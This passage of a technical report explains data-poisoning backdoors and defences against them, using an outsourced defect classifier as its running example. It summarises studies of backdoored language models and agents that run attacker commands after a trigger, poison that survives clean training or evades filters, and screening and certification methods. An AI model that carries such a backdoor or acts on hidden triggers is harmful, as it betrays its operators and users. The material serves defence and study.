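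The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size.

The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model but 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on 260 billion tokens. If a successful attack required a fixed percentage of the training text, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 such documents.

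This may be partly because larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the extra clean text. The clean text also does little to undo the backdoor, presumably because it hardly ever contains the trigger, so the model learns little from it about what should follow the trigger.

### Poisoning a fine-tuning dataset

Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments are closer to what a dataset owner does when it outsources training. If the manufacturer fine-tunes a language model on its inspection notes, it supplies thousands of examples rather than billions of tokens, and a contractor may have written some of them.

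In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Varying the dataset size from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely affected the attack success rate, the share of triggered tests in which the model does what the attacker wanted. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more. One model trained with 100 poisoned examples among 1,000 complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all those without it.

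They also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make GPT-3.5-turbo answer in German after a trigger. The success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. In the largest dataset, 90 examples are 0.09%. A formula they fitted to the results suggests that the number needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. That double logarithm rises only from 1.9 to 2.4 between 1,000 and 100,000 examples. They caution that other formulas might fit as well.

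The training settings had a much larger effect. With 1,000 examples, raising the step size sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. The harmful-request backdoor also required more poisoned examples on GPT-3.5-turbo than on Llama. Souly and colleagues could not determine why, because OpenAI does not publish how its service works.

If similar numbers applied to the manufacturer's images, one dishonest labeller could be enough. If twenty labellers split the work evenly, each would handle 5,000 images, and 90 false labels would be less than 2% of one person's output.

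### Whether clean training removes a backdoor

Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' tests, but by very different amounts. They taught Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, to switch from English to German after a trigger, and then continued its original training on clean text. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data. During fine-tuning, a long run of clean examples after the poisoned ones brought the success rate on Llama close to zero.

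Training directly against the unwanted behaviour worked faster. Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo models on German questions with English answers, and about 100 of these examples reduced the attack's success rate to below 30%. The same training reduced it almost to zero on Pythia. The examples did not contain the trigger, so a defender would not have to know it, but would have to know that the backdoor involved answering in German.

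### A backdoor that survived clean training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor in agents, which are models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The backdoor made the agent issue a command that downloads and runs a program of the attacker's choice. The researchers then put the backdoored models through a full course of training on clean data.

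Researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. All later training used clean data. It taught the models to follow instructions and use a command line, then to prefer safe answers, and ended with tasks that a computer could check.

One trigger was a rare string of symbols that the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name. Such a path can appear in a normal request, so the attacker does not have to do anything once the agent is in use. This trigger also worked with paths that had not appeared in the poisoned documents.

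Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 tries at each of about 1,000 test requests with a trigger, and counted a success if any try contained the attacker's command. They argue that this measure suits a deployed agent, because the agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The single-attempt figures show how often an average try succeeds.

| Weights | File path, any of 32 attempts | File path, single attempt | Rare string, any of 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt |
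|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The headline figure of 92.7% therefore corresponds to about one success in every two attempts. For the rare string, the two measures together show something else. If every request had the same 1.8% chance on each attempt, 32 attempts would succeed at least once for

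1 − (1 − 0.018)³² ≈ 44%

of the requests. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the backdoor worked repeatedly on a few requests and never on most. These are averages over three training runs, which differed widely. For the middle-sized model and the file-path trigger, the any-of-32 figure ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

Standard benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor. After the initial training, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on them, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Without a trigger, the finished agents issued the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

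Clean training even made the backdoor show up more often. With the file-path trigger, the largest model's any-of-32 figure rose from 30.2% after the initial training to 92.0% after the first clean stage, which taught it the format in which agents receive requests and issue commands. A manufacturer that tests a public model before fine-tuning it could therefore miss a backdoor that appears only afterwards.

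The style of the poisoned documents also mattered. The successful ones stated in ordinary prose that the trigger called for the command. Those that imitated conversations with an agent had success rates of only 3.2% with the file path and 0.0% with the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose gave the model a belief that later training didn't correct. That may be why their backdoor survived, while clean training removed some of Souly and colleagues' backdoors.

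### Is it the number of records or the size of the model?

Souly and colleagues found that model size made little difference to how well poisoning worked. They gave larger models more clean text, so any dilution of the poison roughly cancelled out those models' greater ability to learn from few examples. Hu and colleagues found that size made a large difference. In their main experiment, they gave every model the same text with the same poison, so only the ability to learn increased with size, and the poisoning success rate rose with it.

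The two papers also differ on how much poison is enough. Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents in five runs and never saw the attacker's command after clean training. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the text, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 1.4% of requests containing the rare string, and in 0.07% of single attempts. Poisoning the full 0.1% of the text takes roughly half a million documents. Making a model write gibberish straight after training is evidently much easier than making an agent issue a precise command after several rounds of clean training. An owner therefore cannot treat 250 documents, a figure found for one simple behaviour, as a general threshold.

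The link with model size is also less certain than the main results suggest. In single runs with 50,000 documents and the rare string, the any-of-32 figure was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with poison that had no trigger and made models favour one company over another. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 1.3 billion kept about 14%. Ordinary conversations may overwrite a general preference more easily than a response to a rare trigger, but no experiment has compared the two directly.

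Neither Souly and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues tested image classifiers or backdoors that adapt to the situation, such as subtle flaws in the code an agent writes. Both teams put the poison straight into the training data, without giving anyone a chance to find it first. Souly and colleagues did not check whether their gibberish backdoor survives the training that turns a language model into an assistant. The largest model Hu and colleagues tested had 4 billion weights, far fewer than the largest commercial models. The manufacturer's classifier would see every image thirty times, whereas the fine-tuning tests used each example once, so an attacker might need fewer poisoned records to backdoor it than to backdoor GPT-3.5-turbo.

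## Verifying and screening the data before training

Before it encrypts and uploads the images, the manufacturer can verify where each record came from and whether anyone has changed it since. This verification is very reliable within narrow limits. The manufacturer can also screen the dataset for poisoned records and remove them, but how well this works depends on what the attacker did and how often.

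### Recording who supplied what

The US National Security Agency published the guidance *AI Data Security* in May 2025 with CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency), the FBI, and cybersecurity agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends keeping a signed, append-only record of where data came from and how it changed, so that people can add entries but cannot alter old ones. Anyone who revises the data should sign the new version. Even a cropped or resized copy should get its own entry if the owner keeps it.

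The manufacturer's entry for an image would hold its hash, the plant's code, the label and the labeller's code. Each plant should hash and sign its images as soon as the camera takes them. If the contractor returns image files along with the labels, their hashes have to match the ones the plant signed. This would catch a labeller who adds a dab of blue paint with editing software, but not a plant worker who applies real paint before the photo is taken.

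A labeller can still enter a false label, but each entry now records who made it. If the manufacturer finds ten suspicious labels from one of its twenty labellers, it can set aside that person's other 4,990 labels and have someone else redo them.

Pictures from the web have no camera signature to check. The NSA guidance recommends that publishers of web image lists include a hash for every picture, and that users discard any download that does not match. This protects against an attacker who buys a lapsed domain and replaces its pictures. Pictures that the manufacturer collects from the web itself have no earlier hash to compare against. The guidance suggests trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, but photographs of rare casting faults seldom do. The manufacturer would do better to have its own engineers label these pictures, or to leave them out.

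### One signature for 100,000 records

A signed list of 100,000 hashes takes up 3.2 MB. A Merkle tree condenses the list into a single hash, the root, in a way that lets the owner prove things about individual records. The software first computes a hash for each record, called a leaf:

leaf = hash(record number, image hash, label, plant code, labeller code, random number)

It then hashes the leaves in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains. For four records A, B, C and D,

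root = hash(hash(A, B), hash(C, D))

Changing one label changes its leaf and every hash above it, up to the root, so the manufacturer only has to sign the root. As with the hashed list of canaries, the random number prevents anyone from finding a label by trying every possibility. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also includes each record's source, licence and preprocessing in its leaf.

To prove that C belongs to the signed set, the manufacturer shows record C, the leaf of D and the combined hash of A and B. The recipient recomputes the root and checks the signature. Each level of the tree halves the number of hashes, so 100,000 leaves reduce to one root in 17 steps. A proof needs one 32-byte hash per step, or 544 bytes in total. The partner company that owns one of the plants could use such a proof to check that one of its images is in the set with the agreed label, without seeing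 anyone else's images.

The tree also helps locate a change. Two people whose copies differ can compare hashes from the root down, following the branch that differs at each level, and reach the altered record in 17 steps. *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* (2026) applies this idea to datasets and model files and stores the root on a public blockchain. An append-only public log, like the one Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021) define for website certificates in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, would serve the same purpose. If the root is public, an insider with the signing key cannot quietly replace the dataset and sign it again.

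The check has to take place where training starts. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) proposes a Merkle tree for audio data, with training software that verifies the root before loading anything and stops if it does not match. Under the NSA guidance, owners should likewise abort the run and audit the whole database. The plain signed list works about as well here as a tree, since the training job has to read every image anyway. On an ordinary rented machine, however, the operator can delete the check from the software, and only attestation would reveal the deletion.

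These checks detect only changes made after signing, so they miss false labels that a bribed labeller added earlier. The signed "Content Credential" described in C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* can hold a dataset's hash, but it has the same limit. The NSA guidance cautions that such a credential does not show whether the content is true.

### Duplicates, second opinions and a trusted sample

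Screening can begin with records that contradict each other, such as copies of the same picture with different labels. Exact copies have the same hash. To find near-copies, software reduces each picture to a short description that small edits barely affect, then compares the descriptions. Suppose an attacker copies 100 of the manufacturer's crack images, puts a blue dab on each and adds the copies to the dataset labelled "scratch". The search will find 100 pairs of almost identical pictures with different labels. It will also raise false alarms, because castings from the same mould look alike, and it will miss the attack if the attacker relabels the originals instead of copying them.

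A second labeller can catch that. Suppose one person has entered 100 false labels, and someone from another company relabels a random 5% of the images. The chance of missing all 100 is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

On average, the second labeller will see five of them. But if honest labellers disagree on 2% of images, the 5,000 checked images will also produce about 100 honest disagreements, or five for each of the twenty labellers. The bribed labeller will then have about ten, which an honest one could also reach by chance. Sorting the disagreements by type makes the bribed labeller easier to spot. With three kinds of fault, there are six ways to mistake one for another, so an honest labeller will call a crack a scratch about once among the checked images, and the bribed one about six times.

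The manufacturer should also build a small trusted sample, perhaps 500 castings that its own engineers photograph and label. The sample shows what clean data looks like, including how much images within a class naturally vary. Like any ordinary test set, it cannot reveal a backdoor by itself, and relabelling does not catch images that have been altered but are correctly labelled.

### Activation clustering

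A model with the blue-paint backdoor assigns "scratch" to genuine scratches and to painted cracks, but for different reasons. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for that difference in the activations, the list of numbers that a network's last hidden layer computes for each image. Their method works as follows:

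1. Train a model on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training image through the model and save its activations.
3. Within each class, compress the activations to ten numbers per image and divide the images into two groups, so that each image is in the group whose average is nearest.
4. Decide whether one of the groups is poison.

The last step is necessary because the software always forms two groups, even in a clean class. Clean classes mostly split fairly evenly, and never more unevenly than 70 to 30, while a poisoned class usually had one group about the size of the poison. A slower test, which worked better, trains a new model without the suspect group and then uses it to classify that group. If the new model classifies most of the supposed scratches as cracks, they probably are cracks.

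The grouping was almost 100% accurate on handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned. It made no errors on film reviews with 10% poisoned, or on traffic signs with 15% and 33% poisoned. Grouping the digits by their raw pixels was only 58.6% accurate, so the method needs a trained model. After finding the poisoned digits, Chen and colleagues corrected the labels and continued training, which took 14 passes instead of the 80 needed to retrain from scratch.

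Those are large amounts of poison. If the manufacturer has 55,000 images of scratches, 100 painted cracks among them are less than 0.2%. The software would then be more likely to divide the class into, say, bright and dark castings. The activations also separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel, according to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021).

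### Spectral signatures

Instead of dividing a class in two, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a direction in which a few records stand out. They also train a model on the untrusted data first. For every image *x* in a class, they take the list of numbers *R*(*x*) from one of the model's later layers, subtract the class average, and compute

score = ((*R*(*x*) − average) · *v*)²

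Here *v* is the top singular vector, which has length 1 and points in the direction in which the class varies most. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the results, which gives the image's position along that direction.

Suppose each list has only two numbers and the class contains five images, the last of which is poisoned. The average is (5, 5), and the direction of greatest variation is *v* = (0.6, 0.8).

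| Image | *R*(*x*) | Minus the average | Position along *v* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4.6, 2.8) | (−0.4, −2.2) | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | (3.0, 4.0) | (−2.0, −1.0) | −2 | 4 |
| 3 | (5.2, 3.6) | (0.2, −1.4) | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | (3.6, 4.8) | (−1.4, −0.2) | −1 | 1 |
| 5, poisoned | (8.6, 9.8) | (3.6, 4.8) | 6 | 36 |

The poisoned image pulls *v*, the direction of greatest variation, towards itself and so largely determines it. This works because the trigger predicts the label so well that the network learns to amplify it. In the raw pixels, the signal was too weak to detect.

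The owner has to guess the most poisoned records a class might contain, then removes one and a half times that many from every class, starting with the highest scores, and retrains the model from scratch. In one set of tests on CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues put 250 poisoned images into a class of 5,000. One round of removal usually left fewer than 25 of them, and at most 57. After retraining, the attack succeeded about as rarely as on a model trained without poisoned images, and accuracy on normal images did not fall.

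Their theory also shows why small amounts of poison are hard to find. The method is sure to separate the two groups if

(distance between the groups' averages)² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ limits how widely either group spreads in any direction. At 5% poison, the averages have to be about 11σ apart. For 100 poisoned images among 55,000, the distance is 57σ. The method may succeed at shorter distances, but the guarantee no longer applies.

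An attacker can also avoid creating the gap. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the filter on poisoned images that the network represents much like normal members of their class. In most tests, the filter caught none of the 100 poisoned images, even though it flagged 135 images and the researchers had specified which class was poisoned. Spectral signatures are still used, however. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts them to models that process software code, and in *SCRUB-FL* (2026) each participant in a joint training project runs them on its own data.

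### What a good filter would remove

Suppose the manufacturer has a filter that catches 90% of poisoned records and wrongly flags only 1% of clean ones, and that 100 of its 100,000 images are poisoned. The filter flags

0.90 × 100 = 90 poisoned images

0.01 × 99,900 = 999 clean images

Only about one flagged image in twelve is poisoned, and ten poisoned images stay in the dataset. A clean dataset would produce 1,000 flags, so the number of flags is little help in determining whether there was an attack.

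Losing 1% of the clean images would hardly matter if the filter chose them at random, but filters tend to flag unusual images. If only 400 images show cracks from a particular mould, automatic deletion might remove many of them and leave the model worse at finding those cracks. The manufacturer should therefore have a person look at the flagged images. Reviewing 1,089 images at 30 seconds each would take about nine hours. In a text collection of a billion documents, the same error rate would flag ten million, too many for people to review.

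The ten that remain are probably too few for a working backdoor, judging by the 50 to 90 examples that Souly and colleagues needed when fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo. An attacker who expects the filter could insert 1,000 images so that 100 get through, but then almost half of the flagged images would be poisoned, and a reviewer would soon notice the blue paint.

### Phantom Transfer: poison with nothing to see

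Human review depends on poisoned records looking wrong to the reviewer. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, February 2026) presents poisoned text that does not seem to look wrong even when someone examines it.

The researchers told a "teacher" model, either Gemma-3-12B or GPT-4.1, to feel warmly about a target (Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom) and to answer ordinary requests briefly. The requests came from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions for fine-tuning. The researchers then deleted every answer that contained any of about 100 word patterns related to the target, or in which another model detected the slightest sympathy for it. One answer left in the United Kingdom set, to a request to explain what an API is, was "A software intermediary."

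They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B as "students" on these answers. They then asked each student 50 versions of "Name your favourite…" and counted how often it named the target. Students trained on clean answers almost never named it. The attack worked for nearly every combination of teacher, student and target, although GPT-4.1 did not produce an effective pro-Stalin dataset.

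The table gives the success rates for GPT-4.1 mini, trained on Gemma's answers after various defences.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% of the records, as a control | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| AI judge that knows the target and the method | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Another model paraphrases every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
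| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Classifier trained on the poison itself | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

Filters based on word counts or an AI judge found at most 6% of the poisoned records, about the same share as they wrongly flagged in clean data. Draganov and colleagues call the effect of paraphrasing marginal, but on GPT-4.1 it cut the attack's success rate by more than half for three of the four targets. After paraphrasing, the attack still succeeded in 44% of answers for Catholicism, 60% for Reagan, 8% for Stalin and 44% for the United Kingdom. Each test had only 50 questions, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

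They attribute this to faint associations that models have learned between a subject and a way of writing. One answer in the United Kingdom set consoled a bereaved pet owner with "Oh, love, how dreadful", and the paraphrase, "Oh, dear, that's awful", still sounds British. Different models learn similar associations from similar text, so the preference can pass from one company's model to another's.

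The figure of 11 defeated defences needs some qualification, partly because it includes random removal, which nobody would expect to work. The tests of activation clustering and spectral signatures represented the records with a general-purpose text model instead of the model being trained, although both methods depend on what training amplifies. Both methods also look for a minority of records that differ from the rest, but in these tests every record was poisoned. Their failure shows that they don't protect against a supplier who poisons everything, but it is little evidence of how they handle a few bad records among many good ones.

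Phantom Transfer also needs poisoned records to make up a large share of the data. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean answers, 2,000 poisoned records among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. For their backdoors, however, Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned records mattered and the share hardly did. The NSA guidance recommends adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned data. That should weaken Phantom Transfer but would do little against backdoors like the ones Souly and colleagues studied.

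The main experiments planted a preference rather than a dangerous action, and used only short answers. In a variant that planted a trigger, models trained on a half-poisoned dataset were more likely to name Catholicism as their favourite religion when the question mentioned Reagan. This trigger also survived the AI judge and the paraphrasing. The researchers did not formally test whether human readers could spot the poison. They also did not test images, so the manufacturer is exposed mainly through its inspection notes, if a contractor uses its own AI model to write all of them.

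### Poison that screening did find

The same tools work well on cruder attacks. In Draganov and colleagues' comparison tests, word counts and an AI judge each found every record in a dataset whose backdoor used the odd trigger "BadMagick". When told what to look for, the judge also found every record in a dataset designed to give a model Hitler's persona. The records in both datasets contain something a reader can recognise as strange or harmful.

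Another approach compares text with facts from an independent source. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes a study by Alber and colleagues (2025), who replaced 0.001% of a language model's training data with medical misinformation. Harmful answers rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard tests did not change. The researchers checked the model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts such as which drug treats which disease. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful.

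Alber and colleagues screened the model's output rather than its training data. Anyone could run the same check on training text, but a much smaller share of its alarms would be correct, since only about one record in 100,000 would be false. The check also requires a field with well-established facts. The manufacturer has a similar reference in its records of customer returns, which labellers cannot access. If a customer returned a casting because it had cracked but the dataset lists it as scratched, the label is worth rechecking.

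Gupta and Passerone (2026) trained a detector for poisoned images in the large collections that software gathers from the web (*Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*). A public model, ImageBind, turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier uses them to predict whether someone has tampered with the picture. The best version, trained on as few as 100 pictures from a set that was half normal and half poisoned, classified all the remaining ones correctly. It also did best on two collections of faces that were not used to train it.

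The poison in those tests was faint noise, calculated to make a classifier fail. The detectors did less well against a method that keeps the noise as small as possible. They were also trained on examples of poison. Half of each main test set was poisoned, so the results do not show how many false alarms there would be among 100,000 mostly clean images. A painted crack with a false label contains no such noise for this kind of detector to find.

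### What screening can be relied on to catch

Signed hashes will reveal any change made after signing, provided the check runs. The manufacturer can be fairly confident of finding a labeller who has entered a hundred or more false labels of one kind, because a second person can see that they are wrong. Activation clustering and spectral signatures are worth running if an attacker may have poisoned several per cent of a class with a visible trigger and false labels. They require at least one extra training run, on machines that are allowed to access the images.

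None of these methods reliably finds altered images with correct labels, a few dozen poisoned records in a large class, or a bias that runs through everything a supplier delivers. The NSA guidance calls filtering "a best-effort endeavor" and says that prescribing exact methods is currently impractical. The second labeller is probably the manufacturer's best purchase, because relabelling 5,000 images costs a twentieth of the original labelling, requires no assumption about what the trigger looks like, and also corrects accidental labelling errors.

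## Training methods that limit what poisoned records can do

Screening usually misses some poisoned records, and the manufacturer cannot tell how many. Some training methods therefore limit what the remaining poison can do to the finished model. The most ambitious of them produce a certificate, a proof that a prediction cannot change if at most a stated number of records are poisoned. The proof covers every possible attack of that size, so the manufacturer does not have to guess what the trigger looks like.

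### A vote among 250 models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) provides such a proof by having separately trained models vote. The manufacturer would use a hash of each image to assign it to one of 250 groups of about 400 images, then train a separate model on each group. To classify a new casting, it would run the photograph through all 250 models and take the most common answer. Each poisoned record is in only one group, so it can influence only one vote.

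Suppose 160 models vote "crack" for a casting, 70 vote "pore" and 20 vote "scratch". Under the proof's assumption, a single poisoned record gives the attacker full control of its group's model. The attacker's best strategy is to change "crack" votes to "pore" votes, each of which narrows the 90-vote gap by two. With 45 poisoned records, the attacker can at most force a tie, 115 to 115.

Levine and Feizi number the classes and give a tie to the lowest number, so

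certificate = (winner's votes − runner-up's votes − *t*) / 2, rounded down

where *t* is 1 if the runner-up has the lower number and 0 if the winner does. If "crack" is class 0, it wins the tie and the certificate is 45. If "pore" had the lower number, the certificate would be 44. The manufacturer should give "crack" the lowest number anyway, because scrapping a good part is a cheaper mistake than shipping a cracked one.

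The certificate counts the records an attacker inserts or deletes. Replacing a record counts as two changes because the old and new records may be in different groups. So the same vote withstands 45 insertions but only 22 replacements. Changing a label counts as one change if the hash depends only on the image, because the record stays in its group.

Some wrong answers matter more than others. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, calculate how many records an attacker needs to cause a particular wrong answer. In the example, the manufacturer would ship the cracked casting only if "scratch" won. The attacker would have to move 70 votes from "crack" to "scratch" just to reach a tie at 90, so the prediction is safer against this error than the certificate of 45 suggests.

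As Ghitu and Wicker point out, the proof holds even if the dataset is already poisoned. The manufacturer counts the votes of its models, some of which may have been trained on poisoned records. If an attacker inserted at most 45 records, the clean dataset differs from the manufacturer's by at most 45 changes, and a vote among models trained on it would have given the same answer.

All this depends on keeping the groups separate. If the manufacturer assigned images to groups in file order, one extra image at the start would shift all the others and alter every group. Levine and Feizi also had to correct a baseline that adjusted pixel values using statistics from the whole training set, which would have let one record influence every model. Training must be repeatable too, so they sort each group's images and fix the random starting point. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and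 Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the method to linked records, such as the nodes of a network, provided that poisoning one item still affects only one group.

### Learning from 400 images

Models trained on small groups of records are less accurate. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for three image collections. The median certificate is the largest number of training images that can be inserted or deleted while at least half of the test images are still guaranteed a correct answer.

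| Dataset and number of groups | Images per model | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| German traffic signs, 50 | about 784 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
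| German traffic signs, 100 | about 392 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

The last row is closest to the manufacturer's 400 images per model. Going from 50 groups to 100 cut accuracy by a third and lowered the certificate from 20 to 4, because weak models' predictions differ, which leaves narrow margins. The manufacturer might do better because it has only three kinds of fault, so each model would have more than a hundred images of each on average. With 43 kinds of traffic sign, each model had about nine. But if a fault is rare, such as cracks from one mould that appear in 400 images across the whole dataset, each group gets fewer than two of those images on average, and hardly any model will learn to recognise the fault.

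A much better method than partition voting may not exist. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate predictions require *n* clean records, the number of poisoned records that a dataset of *N* records can tolerate is at most proportional to *N*/*n*. If that is right, partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided it uses the models that learn from the fewest examples. Improving it would then mean reducing *n*, for instance by starting from a network that can already detect useful shapes. Whoever trained that network must be trustworthy, though, because a backdoor in it would reach all 250 models.

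Training takes less extra time than the number of models suggests, because each image belongs to only one group. Levine and Feizi's 250 CIFAR-10 models took 0.58 minutes each, or just under two and a half hours in total on one GPU. The method adds more computation after training than during it, because each casting's image has to pass through all 250 models. If each model were a ResNet-50, the model files would take up about 25 GB, more than the training images.

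### When only the labels are suspect

The results are far better if the manufacturer can trust its images and has to doubt only the labels. This is realistic if each plant signs its photographs before the labelling contractor sees them. Levine and Feizi first train a network on all the images without their labels, so it learns to describe a picture as a list of numbers. Each group's model then only has to learn how those lists match the labels in its own group.

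With 250 groups on CIFAR-10, this raised the accuracy of the vote from 55.65% to 90.33% and the median certificate from 5 to 124 changed labels, where the maximum possible with 250 votes is 125. With 1,000 groups, the median certificate rose to 392 changed labels, and accuracy was still 89.02%.

Those figures are still based on the assumption that one false label is enough to control a model. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many false labels it takes to change each model's vote. Suppose ten models vote seven to three, and changing any model's vote takes 30 false labels. An attacker would have to change two votes to produce a tie, which would take 60 false labels. When some models are easier to change than others, the software searches for the combination that requires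 the fewest false labels.

On CIFAR-10, the median certificate calculated this way was 219 changed labels with ten groups and 173 with 1,000 groups. A single model trained on the whole dataset still had some certified predictions at 1,000 changed labels, or 2% of the data. Splitting the data into many groups may therefore reduce accuracy without improving the certificates. However, the calculation is exact only for infinitely wide neural networks. For real networks, it is an approximation that improves with width.

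The manufacturer could also group images by labeller. If twenty people each label 5,000 randomly assigned images, and each person's images train one model, a bribed labeller controls only one of the twenty votes, no matter how many labels they falsify. A 14-to-5 result would stand even if four labellers were dishonest. Each model also trains on 5,000 images instead of 400. This protection fails if labellers can enter labels under each other's codes. SafeNet, a system for several data owners, takes a similar vote among models that the owners train separately.

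### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP), the limit on each record's influence that Citadel++ uses, also limits the effect of poisoned records and needs only one model. At each training step, the software clips every image's gradient to a maximum length. If an image's gradient for two weights is (3, 4), its length is 5, and clipping it to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). The software then adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise and updates the weights. Clipping limits how much a single mislabelled image can change the weights, and the noise hides much of its remaining effect.

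The formal guarantee compares two datasets, A and B, that differ in one record. For any set of possible outcomes,

P(outcome when training on A) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome when training on B) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. With pure DP, δ is zero.

DP is usually used to stop a finished model from leaking its training records. Suppose someone who has bought the manufacturer's model runs a membership test to check whether a photograph was in the training data, and the test wrongly flags 1% of photographs that were not. With pure DP and ε = 0.1, the test can flag at most 1.1% of the photographs that were in the training data, so a flag is almost no evidence that a photograph was used. With ε = 1, the limit is 2.7%.

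DP protects the images from people who receive the model. A cloud company that runs the training can still read them, unless the manufacturer combines DP with a TEE or with encrypted training, as Zhou and colleagues did with FHE. DP also does not hide facts about the whole collection, such as how often castings crack. Each photograph counts as a separate record, so a casting that appears in several photographs has weaker protection than each photograph.

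The same inequality limits poisoning if A is the poisoned dataset and B the clean one. Replacing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. To cover *k* replaced records, imagine swapping them one at a time. Each swap allows another factor of e^ε, so with pure DP

P(outcome with *k* replaced records) ≤ e^(*k*ε) × P(outcome with clean data)

Suppose the random noise in training gives a 1% chance that a model trained on clean data will miss a particular painted crack. With ε = 0.1 and ten replaced records, the factor is e¹, or about 2.72, so the attacker can raise that chance to at most 2.7%. With ε = 1 and the same ten records, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which puts the limit far above 100% and makes it useless.

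Even with ε = 0.1, the limit passes 100% at 47 records. With ε = 1, the limit is 55% for four records and passes 100% at five. Most DP training software also has a δ above zero, which raises the limit slightly with each record swapped. For ten records and ε = 0.1, the total increase is about 16 × δ, or less than 0.02 percentage points if δ is one in 100,000.

Researchers who train image classifiers with DP often choose an ε of 1 or more, because the noise needed for 0.1 reduces accuracy too much. At those settings the proof covers at most a handful of poisoned records. Clipping may still hinder an attack that uses more, but the owner is then relying on experiments instead of a guarantee. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) note that DP training can also introduce harmful biases. The manufacturer's model would probably become worse at recognising rare faults,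 because clipping and noise weaken what it learns from a few unusual images.

### Bounding every weight that training could reach

Sosnin and colleagues propose Abstract Gradient Training, which tracks all the models that an attacker could produce. It keeps a lower and an upper limit for each weight and updates both at every training step so that no permitted attack can push the weight outside them.

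Suppose a weight is 0.50, the step size is 0.1, and four images in a batch have gradients of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3 for that weight. The average is 0.10, so normal training moves the weight to 0.49. Now suppose an attacker can replace one image, and the software clips every gradient to the range −1 to 1.

1. To push the weight down as far as possible, the attacker replaces the image with gradient −0.3 by one with gradient 1. The average becomes 0.425, and the weight falls to 0.4575.
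2. To push it up, the attacker replaces the image with gradient 0.4 by one with gradient −1. The average becomes −0.25, and the weight rises to 0.525.

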